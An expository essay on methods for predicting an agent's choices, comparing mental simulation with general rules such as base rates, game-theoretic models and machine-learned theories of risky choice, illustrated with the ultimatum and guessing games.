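# Predicting an agent's choices: simulating the situation or applying general rules

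## Two ways to predict what an agent will do

Predicting an agent's choice means saying in advance what a particular person, organisation or machine will do in a particular situation. People do this all day, mostly without noticing, when they guess whether the driver ahead will brake or how a friend will take bad news. Economists, negotiators and psychologists do it deliberately, as do AI companies that want to know how a model will behave before they release it. Most methods are of two kinds. A forecaster can apply general rules about how agents of some kind behave, or can simulate the choice by running a process like the agent's own in a situation like the one the agent faces.

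We can try both methods on the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money to divide. The proposer offers a share to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is 10 dollars and the proposer offers 2. The task is to predict whether the responder will accept.

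One forecaster reasons from self-interest. Two dollars is more than nothing, so a responder who cares only about money accepts. Such a responder would also accept one cent, for the same reason.

Another looks up what responders have done in the past. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average and that responders turned down 16 per cent of offers. Those responders gave up money by refusing, contrary to the argument from self-interest. The refusal rate for this offer of two dollars out of ten should be higher than 16 per cent, because the offer is half the average share and Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refuse more often as the share shrinks. Estimating how much higher requires records sorted by the size of the offer.

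The last forecaster imagines herself as the responder, without consulting any records. A stranger keeps eight dollars and offers her two, and she notices what she is inclined to do. If she finds that she would happily give up two dollars to deny the stranger eight, she predicts that the responder will refuse. She predicts a single outcome rather than how often people refuse, and a more easygoing person imagining the same offer would have predicted acceptance.

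The target is the agent whose choice is being predicted. The forecaster who argued from self-interest and the one who argued from past refusals both applied a general rule, a statement about how a class of agents behaves that implies a prediction for a particular case. The forecaster who imagined herself in the chair ran a simulation. She applied a process like the target's own to the target's situation and used the result as her prediction.

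### The aeroplane and the wind tunnel

In *Folk Psychology*, the philosophers Stich and Nichols (1992) explain the difference with the example of an engineer who wants to know how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed. The engineer can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. The wind tunnel still requires some theory, since someone has to decide which properties of the plane the model should share, such as the shape of the wing but presumably not the paint. But the air will flow over the model correctly even if nobody knows the equations.

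They then extend the example to people. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a rising young politician would give a stranger painful electric shocks if someone in authority told him to. The forecaster could collect everything known about the politician's history and character and apply the best available theory of obedience. Or the forecaster could stage the situation, as Stanley Milgram did in his obedience experiments, and observe what other people do, preferably people who resemble the politician.

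A forecaster can also carry out either procedure mentally, but this works differently for planes and people. An engineer who imagines testing a model plane in a wind tunnel can draw only on what he already knows about planes, because no air is actually flowing. A forecaster who imagines a person in a predicament is better placed, because her own mind is the same kind of system as the one she is predicting, and she may be able to use it to run the simulation.

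There is a long-running debate about whether people really do this in folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and other mental states. According to theory-theory, the practice relies on mostly tacit knowledge about how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives one example, the law of the practical syllogism: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to take that action. If you want a newspaper and believe the corner shop sells it, I can infer that you will go there. I can use the law without being able to state it, just as a fluent speaker can use English grammar without being able to state its rules.

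Simulation theory is the rival view, that people use their own minds as models of other people's. The forecaster imagines having the beliefs and desires she thinks the target has, lets her own decision-making work on them "off-line" (without acting on the result), and attributes the decision to the target. On this account she does not need the law of the practical syllogism, because her own mind already makes decisions in roughly the way the law describes.

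The phrase "other things being equal" matters a great deal in the ultimatum game. The responder wants two dollars, but may also want not to be treated as a fool, and the law doesn't specify which desire wins. Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, considers this a general problem with the idea of an explicit folk theory, because nobody can write one down in enough detail to settle when one motive will overrule another. He adds that the number of possible lines of reasoning becomes unmanageable. Someone who wants a small coffee, and has the coins for a machine that sells only large ones, might buy a large cup and drink half. She might also wait for a stranger to buy one and offer to pay for half of it. Both plans fit her beliefs and desires. Forecasters expect the first because it is what they would do themselves, so they are partly simulating her while appearing to apply a theory.

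### Four things that go by the name of simulation

So far "simulation" has covered both a woman thinking in a chair and a staged experiment with volunteers, which require quite different things from a forecaster. It helps to distinguish between imagining a situation, acting it out, using a stand-in for the target, and running the target itself or a copy of it.

Imagining the agent's situation takes the least effort but requires the most knowledge of the agent's point of view. Morton describes a driver who sees a deer run into the road in front of the car ahead. She can anticipate that the other driver will brake and swerve left by working through his decision herself. To do this properly, she has to include the deer, which he can see, and leave out her own car, which he may not know is behind him. If she knows that he hates deer more than he loves his car, she must also replace her own wish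 to avoid a collision with a wish to have one. She doesn't need a theory of how minds work, but she does need a good deal of information, and she has to keep her own preferences from affecting the prediction.

In role-play, also called simulated interaction, several people act out a situation as the parties involved, and the forecaster uses the decision they reach as the prediction. She has to describe the roles and the stakes fairly, but she doesn't have to guess how each side will respond to the other's moves, because the players decide that themselves.

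A stand-in is a person or model that takes the target's place. The volunteers in the Milgram-style experiment are stand-ins for the politician. A forecaster can also be her own stand-in if she actually puts herself in the situation. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1997) describes one of the pair predicting what the other will believe after adding 123, 456 and 789 on paper. He does the sum himself and assumes his colleague will believe the same answer. He could also swallow a drug to find out how it would affect his colleague. Stich and Nichols call this actual-situation simulation and regard it as beyond dispute, since people can do it and sometimes do. They treat imagined simulation as an ingenious hypothesis that needs its own evidence, because it requires the mind to run more or less normally on pretend beliefs and desires. But actual-situation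 simulation is often impractical. A forecaster won't burn down her own house to find out how a neighbour will react to a fire. And if the target wants different things from her, she can't simply decide to want them. She has to find someone who does, and for that she needs to know which similarities matter.

The drug case also shows why the label "simulation" causes confusion. Jane Heal, one of the founders of simulation theory, confines mental simulation to thinking in which one thought gives a reason for the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a person who has taken a drug. A forecaster can't discover the drug's effect on him by imagining it. The forecaster could take the drug too, but that would not count as mental simulation. Stich and Nichols use the word broadly enough to include taking the drug. In this case, they and Heal disagree only about how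 many of the four procedures the word should cover.

Running the target itself, or a copy of it, is only a thought experiment when the target is human. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) imagines predicting what someone else's heart will do after three flights of stairs by unhooking her own, feeding it pretend inputs and watching the output. She suggests that using a spare heart might be safer, and then imagines a spare mind. An exact copy is sure to be like the target, so the forecaster only has to get the situation right. With a human, the closest alternative is to put the same person through the situation twice, and that person remembers the first time. But a developer can run the same AI model on a situation as often as it likes before release.

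### Does simulation turn into theory?

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that simulation is theory in disguise. Suppose I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask myself what I will do when the wind blows. My answer depends on what I know about bridges. If I wrongly believe that no bridge can carry more than its own weight, and I imagine a three-ton elephant stepping onto a two-ton bridge, I will imagine the bridge collapsing. Dennett said the same is true when I pretend to have your beliefs. The pretence relies on my knowledge of minds, which amounts to something like a theory.

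Heal and Alvin Goldman answered that the bridge is a misleading example because people are nothing like bridges. When the simulator and the target are the same kind of system, the simulator can run the process itself without a description of it. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes Goldman's two conditions. The same process, or a relevantly similar one, must drive both the simulation and the target, and both must start from the same or relevantly similar states. If both conditions hold, the simulator and the target end up in matching states, even if the simulator doesn't know how the process works.

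Frank Jackson challenged this view in *All that can be at issue in the theory-theory/simulation debate* (1999). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, a simulator who relies on being similar to the target has to assume that similarity, and the assumption must come from a general principle such as "human beings are psychologically alike", which is itself a piece of theory. The encyclopedia's reply is that a process can depend on a fact without anyone knowing the fact. For example, salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows about that structure.

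The reply succeeds against the claim that nobody can simulate without a theory, but it helps less when a forecaster has to decide how far to trust a simulation. The woman who imagines herself in the responder's place can predict what he will do without any view on whether she resembles him. If someone asks her to bet on that prediction, she needs a reason to think she does resemble him, and the reason will be a general statement about people or about people like him. Jackson's point therefore still applies to relying on simulations.

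Philosophers have not agreed on how to answer a subtler version of the collapse. On an account of tacit knowledge that Davies helped to develop, a system tacitly knows a principle if some part of it plays the same role in causing its conclusions that the principle would play in proving them. A mind running a simulation may well count as knowing a psychological theory by that standard. Davies thinks the simulationist can avoid the collapse if the simulator imagines the world as the target takes it to be ("the chocolate is in the box") rather than facts about beliefs ("I believe the chocolate is in the box"). Heal doubts this. Her unhooked heart has a size, a layout and a muscular resilience, each of which affects a range of predictions as an axiom would, so on this definition anyone who can consult a heart has a tacit theory of hearts. In *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, Ravenscroft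 finds little danger of collapse when people simulate reasoning about what is true, but a great deal when they simulate reasoning about what to do, provided that such reasoning works as Hume thought, with desires setting the ends. That is awkward for the simulationist, since predicting a choice means predicting what someone will decide to do.

The methods differ in what the forecaster has to be able to state. An engineer can get a measurement from a model in a wind tunnel without being able to write down the equation, even for a wing that no textbook equation handles well. This seems to hold in practice even if one says, in a generous sense, that the model "knows" aerodynamics.

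The two methods also fail in different ways. A simulation requires the forecaster to be similar to the agent and to have correct inputs, and she can't tell from a wrong prediction alone which of the two was missing. If she predicts that the responder will take the two dollars and he refuses, he may be touchier than she is. Or he may have thought the sum was 100 dollars, in which case their minds could be identical and she was wrong about his situation. Fidelity is how closely a simulated situation matches the real one in the things that affect the choice.

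A forecaster can apply a general rule without having a mind like the agent's or a vivid picture of the situation. The forecaster does have to assign the case to a class, and most cases belong to several. A responder offered two dollars is playing an ultimatum game, playing for small stakes, and perhaps playing under the strategy method, in which responders say in advance which offers they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refuse less often when the sum is larger and more often under the strategy method, so the predicted refusal rate depends on which class the forecaster picks. If the responder is the first person to play a new variant, the nearest class may be a poor guide.

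### How people predict, and which method predicts better

Most of the philosophical literature is about a descriptive question. In *Interpretation psychologized* (1989), Goldman asks how ordinary people arrive at judgements about other people's attitudes. Theory-theorists dispute his answer, partly with evidence from the mistakes people make. A forecaster usually wants to know instead which procedure gives the right answer more often. The two questions are easy to confuse because the same examples are used for both.

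An argument about which method people's brains use can be good and still be nearly worthless for deciding which method predicts well. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, defends simulation largely on the grounds that a brain that can use itself as a stand-in for similar brains doesn't need to store and run a general theory of them. He argues that it can assume others share its facts and correct only the discrepancies, much as video compression records only what changes from one frame to the next. This is a reason to expect evolution to have favoured simulation, but it gives little reason to expect simulation to be accurate about a stranger with unusual beliefs, where the discrepancies are large and easy to miss. Conversely, even if people never simulate each other, a company could still learn a lot by staging a negotiation with actors.

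By 1997, Stich and Nichols had come to think it was pointless to ask whether theory or simulation "wins" as an account of how people predict each other, because "simulation" covers too many different processes. They thought the useful question was which process people use for which kind of prediction. The same advice applies to the practical question of which method to use, because a method may work better for predicting how an agent will answer arithmetic problems than how it will act in a quarrel.

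### How to judge a forecast

Comparing methods by the share of their predictions that come true, the obvious measure, can be badly misleading. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 100 responders face the two-dollar offer and 40 refuse it. A forecaster who tosses a coin for each responder will be right about 50 times. This chance accuracy depends on the number of options, so with four possible decisions, blind guessing would be right about 25 times in 100.

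The base rate, which is how often a behaviour has occurred in similar cases, is harder to beat than a coin flip. If 60 of 100 responders accept, someone who knows only that most accept can predict "accept" every time and be right 60 times. A method that gets 62 right beats a coin flip comfortably but the base rate by only two. The base rate is even harder to beat when one choice is rare. If only 5 in 100 refused, a method with 90 per cent accuracy would be less accurate than always predicting "accept", which would be right 95 times.

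Sometimes the forecaster cares less about the level than about the direction of change, such as whether refusals will rise or fall if the sum goes from 10 dollars to 1,000. Someone who predicts a fall from 30 per cent to 20, when the true fall is from 40 to 25, has both levels wrong but the direction right, which may be all that a person choosing between two designs needs. The baseline is again random guessing, which is right half the time if the only answers are up and down, and a third of the time if "no change" is also a possible answer.

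Probability forecasts need a calibration test, which compares the probabilities or rates a forecaster states with the frequencies observed later. About 70 per cent of the responders given a 70 per cent chance of refusing should refuse. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If 40 of 100 responders refuse, a forecaster who gave each of them a 40 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast doesn't show which responders were more likely to refuse. Suppose a second forecaster gives 50 responders she considers touchy a 70 per cent chance of refusing and the other 50 a 10 per cent chance. If 35 of the first group and 5 of the second refuse, she is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecast is far more informative.

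The difference shows up in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a refusal, 0 for an acceptance), so lower is better. A forecaster who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25, one who always says "40 per cent" scores 0.24, and the one who separated the two groups scores 0.15.

A rule drawn from records comes with a rate, so these tests apply to it directly. Imagining the situation once gives only one answer, so to get a probability from simulation, the forecaster has to repeat it with many people or many runs of the same system. If ten friends imagine receiving the two-dollar offer and seven refuse it, the refusal rate is 70 per cent. That rate predicts responders' choices only to the extent that the friends are like them.

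## Applying general rules: base rates and theories of choice

The simplest general rule is to start from a base rate. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, looks up the rate, and adjusts it only if she has strong evidence about this particular agent. For a new AI model, the obvious starting point is how often the previous version did the same thing.

Suppose a company is suing a supplier, and its lawyers want to know whether the supplier will settle before trial. They find 200 similar disputes, of which 180 ended in a settlement, so they start at 90 per cent. Then the supplier's chief executive tells a newspaper that she will never settle. Executives often say such things and settle anyway. Suppose that 30 per cent of the defendants who settled had made a similar public vow, compared with 60 per cent of those who went to trial. The vow is then twice as common among defendants who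 went to trial, so it doubles the odds of a trial from 1:9 to 2:9. The chance of a settlement falls from 90 per cent to 82 per cent. To make a trial more likely than a settlement, the lawyers would need evidence more than nine times as common among defendants who went to trial as among those who settled.

### Formulas and expert judgement

Lawyers who have no such counts and weigh the vow in their heads are using what psychologists call the clinical method. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define it as human judgement that relies on informal contemplation and sometimes on discussion with others. The mechanical method instead uses an equation or other fixed procedure to turn the same data into a prediction. Meehl first compared the two in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*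 (1954), using about twenty studies in which clinicians and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the clinicians in only 6 to 16 per cent. The two were close in the rest. The formula's usual advantage is therefore modest, but it takes almost no effort to apply and, unlike a tired expert, gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

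Clinical judgement is different from simulation. A psychologist who reads a file and predicts that a patient will drop out of treatment may never have imagined being the patient. She is more likely to be applying her own rules, such as "people who miss the second appointment don't come back", without writing them down or weighting them consistently. Many of the outcomes in these studies, such as diagnoses, weren't choices. The studies mostly compare two ways of applying general knowledge, and they give little indication of how well a forecaster would do by working through the target's decision as if it were her own.

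Meehl thought that a forecaster should sometimes override the formula. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, the sociologist should discard the equation's prediction. In the terms of the lawsuit example, the evidence is overwhelming, because a fresh fracture is far more common among people who stay at home than among people who go out. The equation omits broken legs because hardly anyone in the original data had one.

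The broken leg is a good exception because anyone can verify it and nobody disputes how it affects an evening out. The chief executive's vow is not, because its effect is open to dispute. Experts tend to find too many exceptions. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989), a review of the research, concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula do so too often, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

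### The inside view and the outside view

Daniel Kahneman describes how he and a team of experts ignored a base rate that one of them already knew. In the 1970s they were working in Israel on a school curriculum and textbook about judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

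He then asked Seymour Fox, the group's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the rest, said about 40 per cent of them had never finished. The others had taken seven to ten years, as far as he could recall. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox said it was slightly below average. They carried on anyway, and the book took another eight years. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

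Kahneman calls the team's method the inside view, in which people forecast from the particulars of the case, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. Fox's answer to the second question was the outside view, a forecast based on what happened in similar cases. The outside view gave a 40 per cent or higher chance of never finishing, an outcome the written estimates had not included.

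The inside view has something in common with simulation, since the team members imagined themselves doing the remaining work. They matched the target perfectly because they were predicting their own behavior, but they got the situation wrong. They imagined the writing and left out the illnesses, divorces and trouble with officials that Kahneman blames for the delay. Nobody could have listed those events in advance, but Fox's figures already reflected such events because other teams had suffered similar ones.

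The outside view, like any base rate, depends on which class the predictor chooses. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Fox considered teams that had set out to write a new curriculum, but he could have considered projects for the same ministry. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases, so its rate is less precise. A settlement rate of 90 per cent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points if it comes from 200 disputes, and more than 9 if it comes from 10.

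There is no formula for choosing the right reference class, but a forecaster can try several and see whether they agree. If the base rate is 90 per cent in one class and 60 per cent in another, the gap is a better guide to her uncertainty than the standard error of either rate. She should avoid choosing the class after forming an opinion, because a determined forecaster can nearly always find one that supports her view.

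### Guessing two-thirds of the average

When nobody has faced a situation before, there may be no useful base rate. A forecaster can then predict the choice from a theory about what agents want and how they reason. Game theorists often illustrate this with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

Since the average can't exceed 100, two-thirds of it can't exceed 66.7, and there is no point in picking anything higher. But if nobody goes above 66.7, there is no point in going above 44.4. The same argument then rules out anything above 29.6, and repeating it rules out every number except 0. If everyone picks 0, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing her own choice alone.

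When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with students for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), nobody chose the equilibrium, 0, in the first round. The average guess was about 37, and many guesses fell near 33 or 22. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game with more than 19,000 readers, whose average guess was 32.4. A forecaster who predicted the equilibrium would have been badly wrong both times, and a player who chose it would have lost.

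The clusters near 33 and 22 suggested to Nagel that people reason only a step or two. In level-k models, a level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2. Each further level lowers the guess by another third, towards 0.

It is a bit odd for a level-2 player to be clever enough to think about level-1 players and yet to believe that nobody picks at random. Camerer, Ho and Chong changed this in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). Their players know that the others reason to different depths, although each player still believes that nobody reasons as far as she does. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

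$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^{k}}{k!}$$

where τ is the average number of steps. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of about 1.5 fitted many different games. With that value, 22 per cent of players take no steps and 33 per cent take one. A two-step player therefore thinks that 40 per cent of her opponents are guessing at random and 60 per cent are choosing 33.3. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, which is 26.7.

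| Steps of reasoning | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess in a level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, averaging 50 | random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Weighting the cognitive-hierarchy guesses by the shares gives an average of about 33.5, close to the Danish readers' average and a few points below that of Nagel's students. As players take more steps, guesses in this model level off just above 22, because even the deepest thinker expects many opponents not to think hard, which is a sound assumption for anyone who wants to win.

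The model still needs a value for τ, which has to be estimated from past play and differs between groups of players. It also describes first attempts, and guesses can change with practice. When Nagel's students repeated the game, their guesses fell towards 0 round by round, so the equilibrium may predict experienced players' guesses fairly well even though it predicts newcomers' guesses poorly.

### Allowing for mistakes

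Players also make mistakes, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into game theory in the 1990s with the idea of quantal response, in which a better option is more likely to be chosen but never certain. In the usual logit version, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]}}$$

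where EU is the expected utility of each option and η measures how closely the player follows the difference between them. If η is 0, she tosses a coin. As η grows, she almost always takes the better option.

A responder in the ultimatum game can accept an offer of 2 dollars or refuse and get nothing. If he cares only about money and η is 1 per dollar, he accepts with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent, and refuses 12 per cent of the time. If the offer is 4 dollars, he refuses 2 per cent of the time. The formula predicts some refusals, which pure self-interest without noise would not, and fewer as the offer grows. But it predicts the same 12 per cent whether the 2 dollars come out of 10 or are half of 4. Real responders refuse more often when their share is smaller, as Oosterbeek and colleagues found. Adding noise to self-interest reproduces part of this pattern, but for the wrong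 reason, and a forecaster has to include fairness in the utilities to predict the rest.

In a game where both players move at once, expected utility also depends on what a player thinks her opponent will do. Level-k reasoning can supply that belief. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) tested expected utility combined with level-k reasoning on 2,416 two-player games in which each player chooses between two options. Each of 4,900 people recruited online played 20 games against changing opponents without learning the results, which gave more than 90,000 first attempts.

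Zhu and colleagues scored each theory on a scale from random guessing, at 0 per cent, to the accuracy of a plain neural network with no theory built in, at 100 per cent. Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent. A model in which players think one step ahead, make quantal-response errors and dislike risk scored 82 per cent. When a neural network set that model's depth of reasoning and levels of noise separately for each game, the score rose to 97 per cent. That means the model was almost as accurate as the plain network, which may itself miss something.

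Accounting for how hard each game is recovered most of the missing accuracy. People respond sensibly to payoffs in easy games and much more erratically in complicated ones, so a single value of η is wrong for nearly every game. Zhu and colleagues used this pattern to build an index of difficulty. In 500 new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their answers when a game scored higher on the index, though the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). All of these results come from small, fully specified laboratory games, and game theorists have shown little advantage over novices in forecasting real conflicts.

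### Choosing between gambles

Psychologists have tested theories of choice most thoroughly on gambles, where there is no opponent to think about. For decades most of them worked with versions of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give small probabilities too much weight. One common version gives a gain of z the value $z^{\alpha}$ and replaces its probability p with the weight

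$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

Suppose someone can choose between 3 dollars for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 32 dollars, which is worth 3.20 dollars on average. If α is 0.9, δ is 0.8 and γ is 0.6, she treats the 10 per cent chance as if it were nearly 18 per cent and values the gamble at about 4.65 dollars, so she takes it.

Ido Erev and colleagues ran an open competition in 2015 to see which theory best predicted such choices. Entrants received data from past experiments and had to predict choices in new problems. The organisers deliberately included the kinds of problem that prospect theory handles well, but the best entries were variants of a different model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). Erev and colleagues described BEAST in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017). Entries that relied on machine learning without any theory of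 behaviour did poorly.

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes BEAST as combining sensitivity to expected values with partly biased mental sampling. In the model, a person estimates each gamble's average value, imagines a handful of outcomes from each, and picks the gamble that does better when the estimate and the imagined outcomes are combined. Some of the imagined outcomes follow the true probabilities, while others are biased, for example because the person treats all outcomes as equally likely or focuses on the worst one.

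Small samples can reverse the choice in the example above. Someone who imagines five plays of the 10 per cent gamble will imagine no wins 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). She then sees only zeros, so the certain 3 dollars look better. People often neglect rare events when they learn from experience, although they tend to overweight them when they only read the odds. The competition included both kinds of choice, since participants faced each problem 25 times and saw results only from the sixth time on.

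A computer running BEAST also draws imaginary samples, but it is still applying a theory, because someone had to write down how people sample. Any mistake in that description carries over into the forecast.

*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations and the Potential Benefit of Prediction Competitions* describes the outcome as part of a wider pattern, in which researchers rely on a narrow set of assumptions for decades even though other assumptions would predict better. An open competition reduces the pressure to conform, because an entry only has to predict well.

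### Combining theory with machine learning

The failure of machine learning in 2015 may have come from a shortage of data. The competition covered only 150 problems. Joshua Peterson and colleagues therefore collected choices on more than 13,000 problems through an online labour market, and published the results in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They trained a series of neural networks, starting with one that had to behave like a classical theory and removing the constraints one by one. The network with the fewest constraints predicted best. In the classical theories, a gamble has a value that doesn't depend on what else is on offer. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), a short commentary, identifies this as the main reason for the low accuracy of the popular models. (Other researchers have since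 trained a language model, Centaur, on records from many kinds of psychology experiment.)

A network with enough data could do without a theory, but that did not make theory useless. Organisers from the Technion and the Hebrew University held a second competition in 2018, this time encouraging machine learning. They drew the 60 test problems and collected people's choices only after announcing the contest, so nobody could tune a model to the answers. Of the 20 models submitted in time, 19 made some use of behavioural theory.

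The winner was BEAST-GB, which Plonsky, Apel and colleagues describe in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019, revised and published in 2025). It feeds each problem's features and BEAST's prediction into gradient boosting, a learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This lets BEAST-GB adjust BEAST's prediction where it tends to be wrong.

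Plonsky and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and the observed share of people choosing an option. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. They also report completeness,

$$\frac{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{unavoidable error}}$$

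where the unavoidable error is what a perfect model would still show because each experiment samples only some people. The ceiling here is an estimate of perfection, unlike the neural network that served as the ceiling for two-player games. They compared the two models on the 2018 competition, on Peterson's online data and on a collection of 15 older experiments.

| Data | BEAST, without refitting | BEAST-GB |
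|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition | 88.9% complete | 92.6% complete |
| Peterson's online data | 65.8% | 96.2% |
| 15 older experiments | 36% | 94.8% |

On the online data, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0084, a typical miss of about 9 points. One of Peterson's best networks had an error of 0.0113, or nearly 11 points. BEAST-GB was already slightly more accurate than that network after training on 176 problems, while the network had trained on about 9,000. The theory greatly reduced the amount of training data needed. It also improved accuracy when the model trained on the full data, since removing everything derived from BEAST raised the error from 0.0084 to 0.0092.

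Which theory of risky choice predicts best depends on the problems. In the 15 older experiments, the best purely behavioural model was a version of prospect theory, at 93.8 per cent, and BEAST did very badly. Those experiments used simple gambles without feedback, and many offered options of very different average value. BEAST's designers had assumed that people give average value a lot of weight, but in many of these experiments people gave it little. BEAST still ranked the problems in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.82 between its predictions and the observed rates, so the learning method could correct the bias and use the ranking. Even with this correction, BEAST's final lead over prospect theory was only one percentage point.

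A learning method like this can make the final prediction hard to explain. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, tried to avoid that by rewriting BEAST itself in a form that a computer can fit directly to data. The result scales to larger data sets, and its parameters still have psychological meaning.

### Carrying a model to a new setting

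In most of these tests, the new problems came from the same source as the old ones. A forecaster usually has to take a model fitted to one group of people or one kind of problem and apply it to another, and the model can then predict poorly even when both sets of data concern gambles.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained a neural network on laboratory data from the 2015 competition. Its mean squared error was 0.0053 on new problems from the competition and 0.0277 on Peterson's online data, which correspond to typical misses of about 7 and 17 percentage points. A network trained on the much larger online data set also did worse on the laboratory problems than on its own, so a large data set evidently doesn't guarantee a general model of how people choose.

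The online choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory ones, even when one gamble was plainly better, offering at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. Thomas and colleagues suspected that online participants were less careful. When they assumed that some participants were guessing and the others made noisier choices, the laboratory network's error on the online data fell from 0.0277 to 0.0153. These assumptions account for more than half of the discrepancy. The network had captured much of what people prefer but did not account for how much attention they were paying.

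To test transfer, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, gathered data from 14 papers on 44 groups of participants, who had stated the certain sum they considered as good as a gamble. Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories, expected utility and prospect theory, with two "black boxes", flexible learning methods that contain no economic theory. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

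When the training and test data came from the same group, the black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a ratio of 1 means no loss from the transfer. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the forest had much larger errors when transfer went badly.

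The black boxes did poorly when the new group of people faced different gambles from the old one. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well, so the problem is mostly not that flexible methods pick up the quirks of one group. For a prize larger than any in its training data, a decision tree can do little except repeat its prediction for the largest prize in that data. Prospect theory has a formula that covers any prize, and the formula is usually not too far off.

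Results from BEAST-GB suggest that a flexible model can also transfer to new experiments, at least when it is trained on more varied data. Plonsky and colleagues trained it on 14 of the 15 older experiments and had it predict the remaining one, repeating this for each experiment in turn. It was 85 per cent complete on average, about ten points less than when it was trained on data from the same experiments. BEAST-GB used a theory and data from 14 experiments, whereas Andrews and colleagues trained their black boxes on one group, without a theory.

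The same 15 experiments also allowed a direct comparison between BEAST-GB and base rates. Nearly a third of the problems appeared in more than one experiment, so a forecaster could predict the choices in one by copying the rate observed for the identical problem in the others, which is a very close reference class. BEAST-GB's error was 10 per cent lower than that of the copied rates. None of the behavioural theories did this on its own. Each observed rate is slightly off because it comes from a limited sample of people in one laboratory, whereas the model uses patterns shared across thousands of other choices.

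### Inferring a routine from what an agent does

Forecasters often see someone act without knowing what that person wants. The traditional approach is to infer the person's goals and beliefs from their actions so far, then work out what someone with those goals and beliefs would do next. This takes a lot of computation, because many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same few actions. But much everyday behaviour follows a routine. A pedestrian at a crossing waits for the green light and then walks, and a driver who knows the routine can predict this without knowing where the pedestrian is going.

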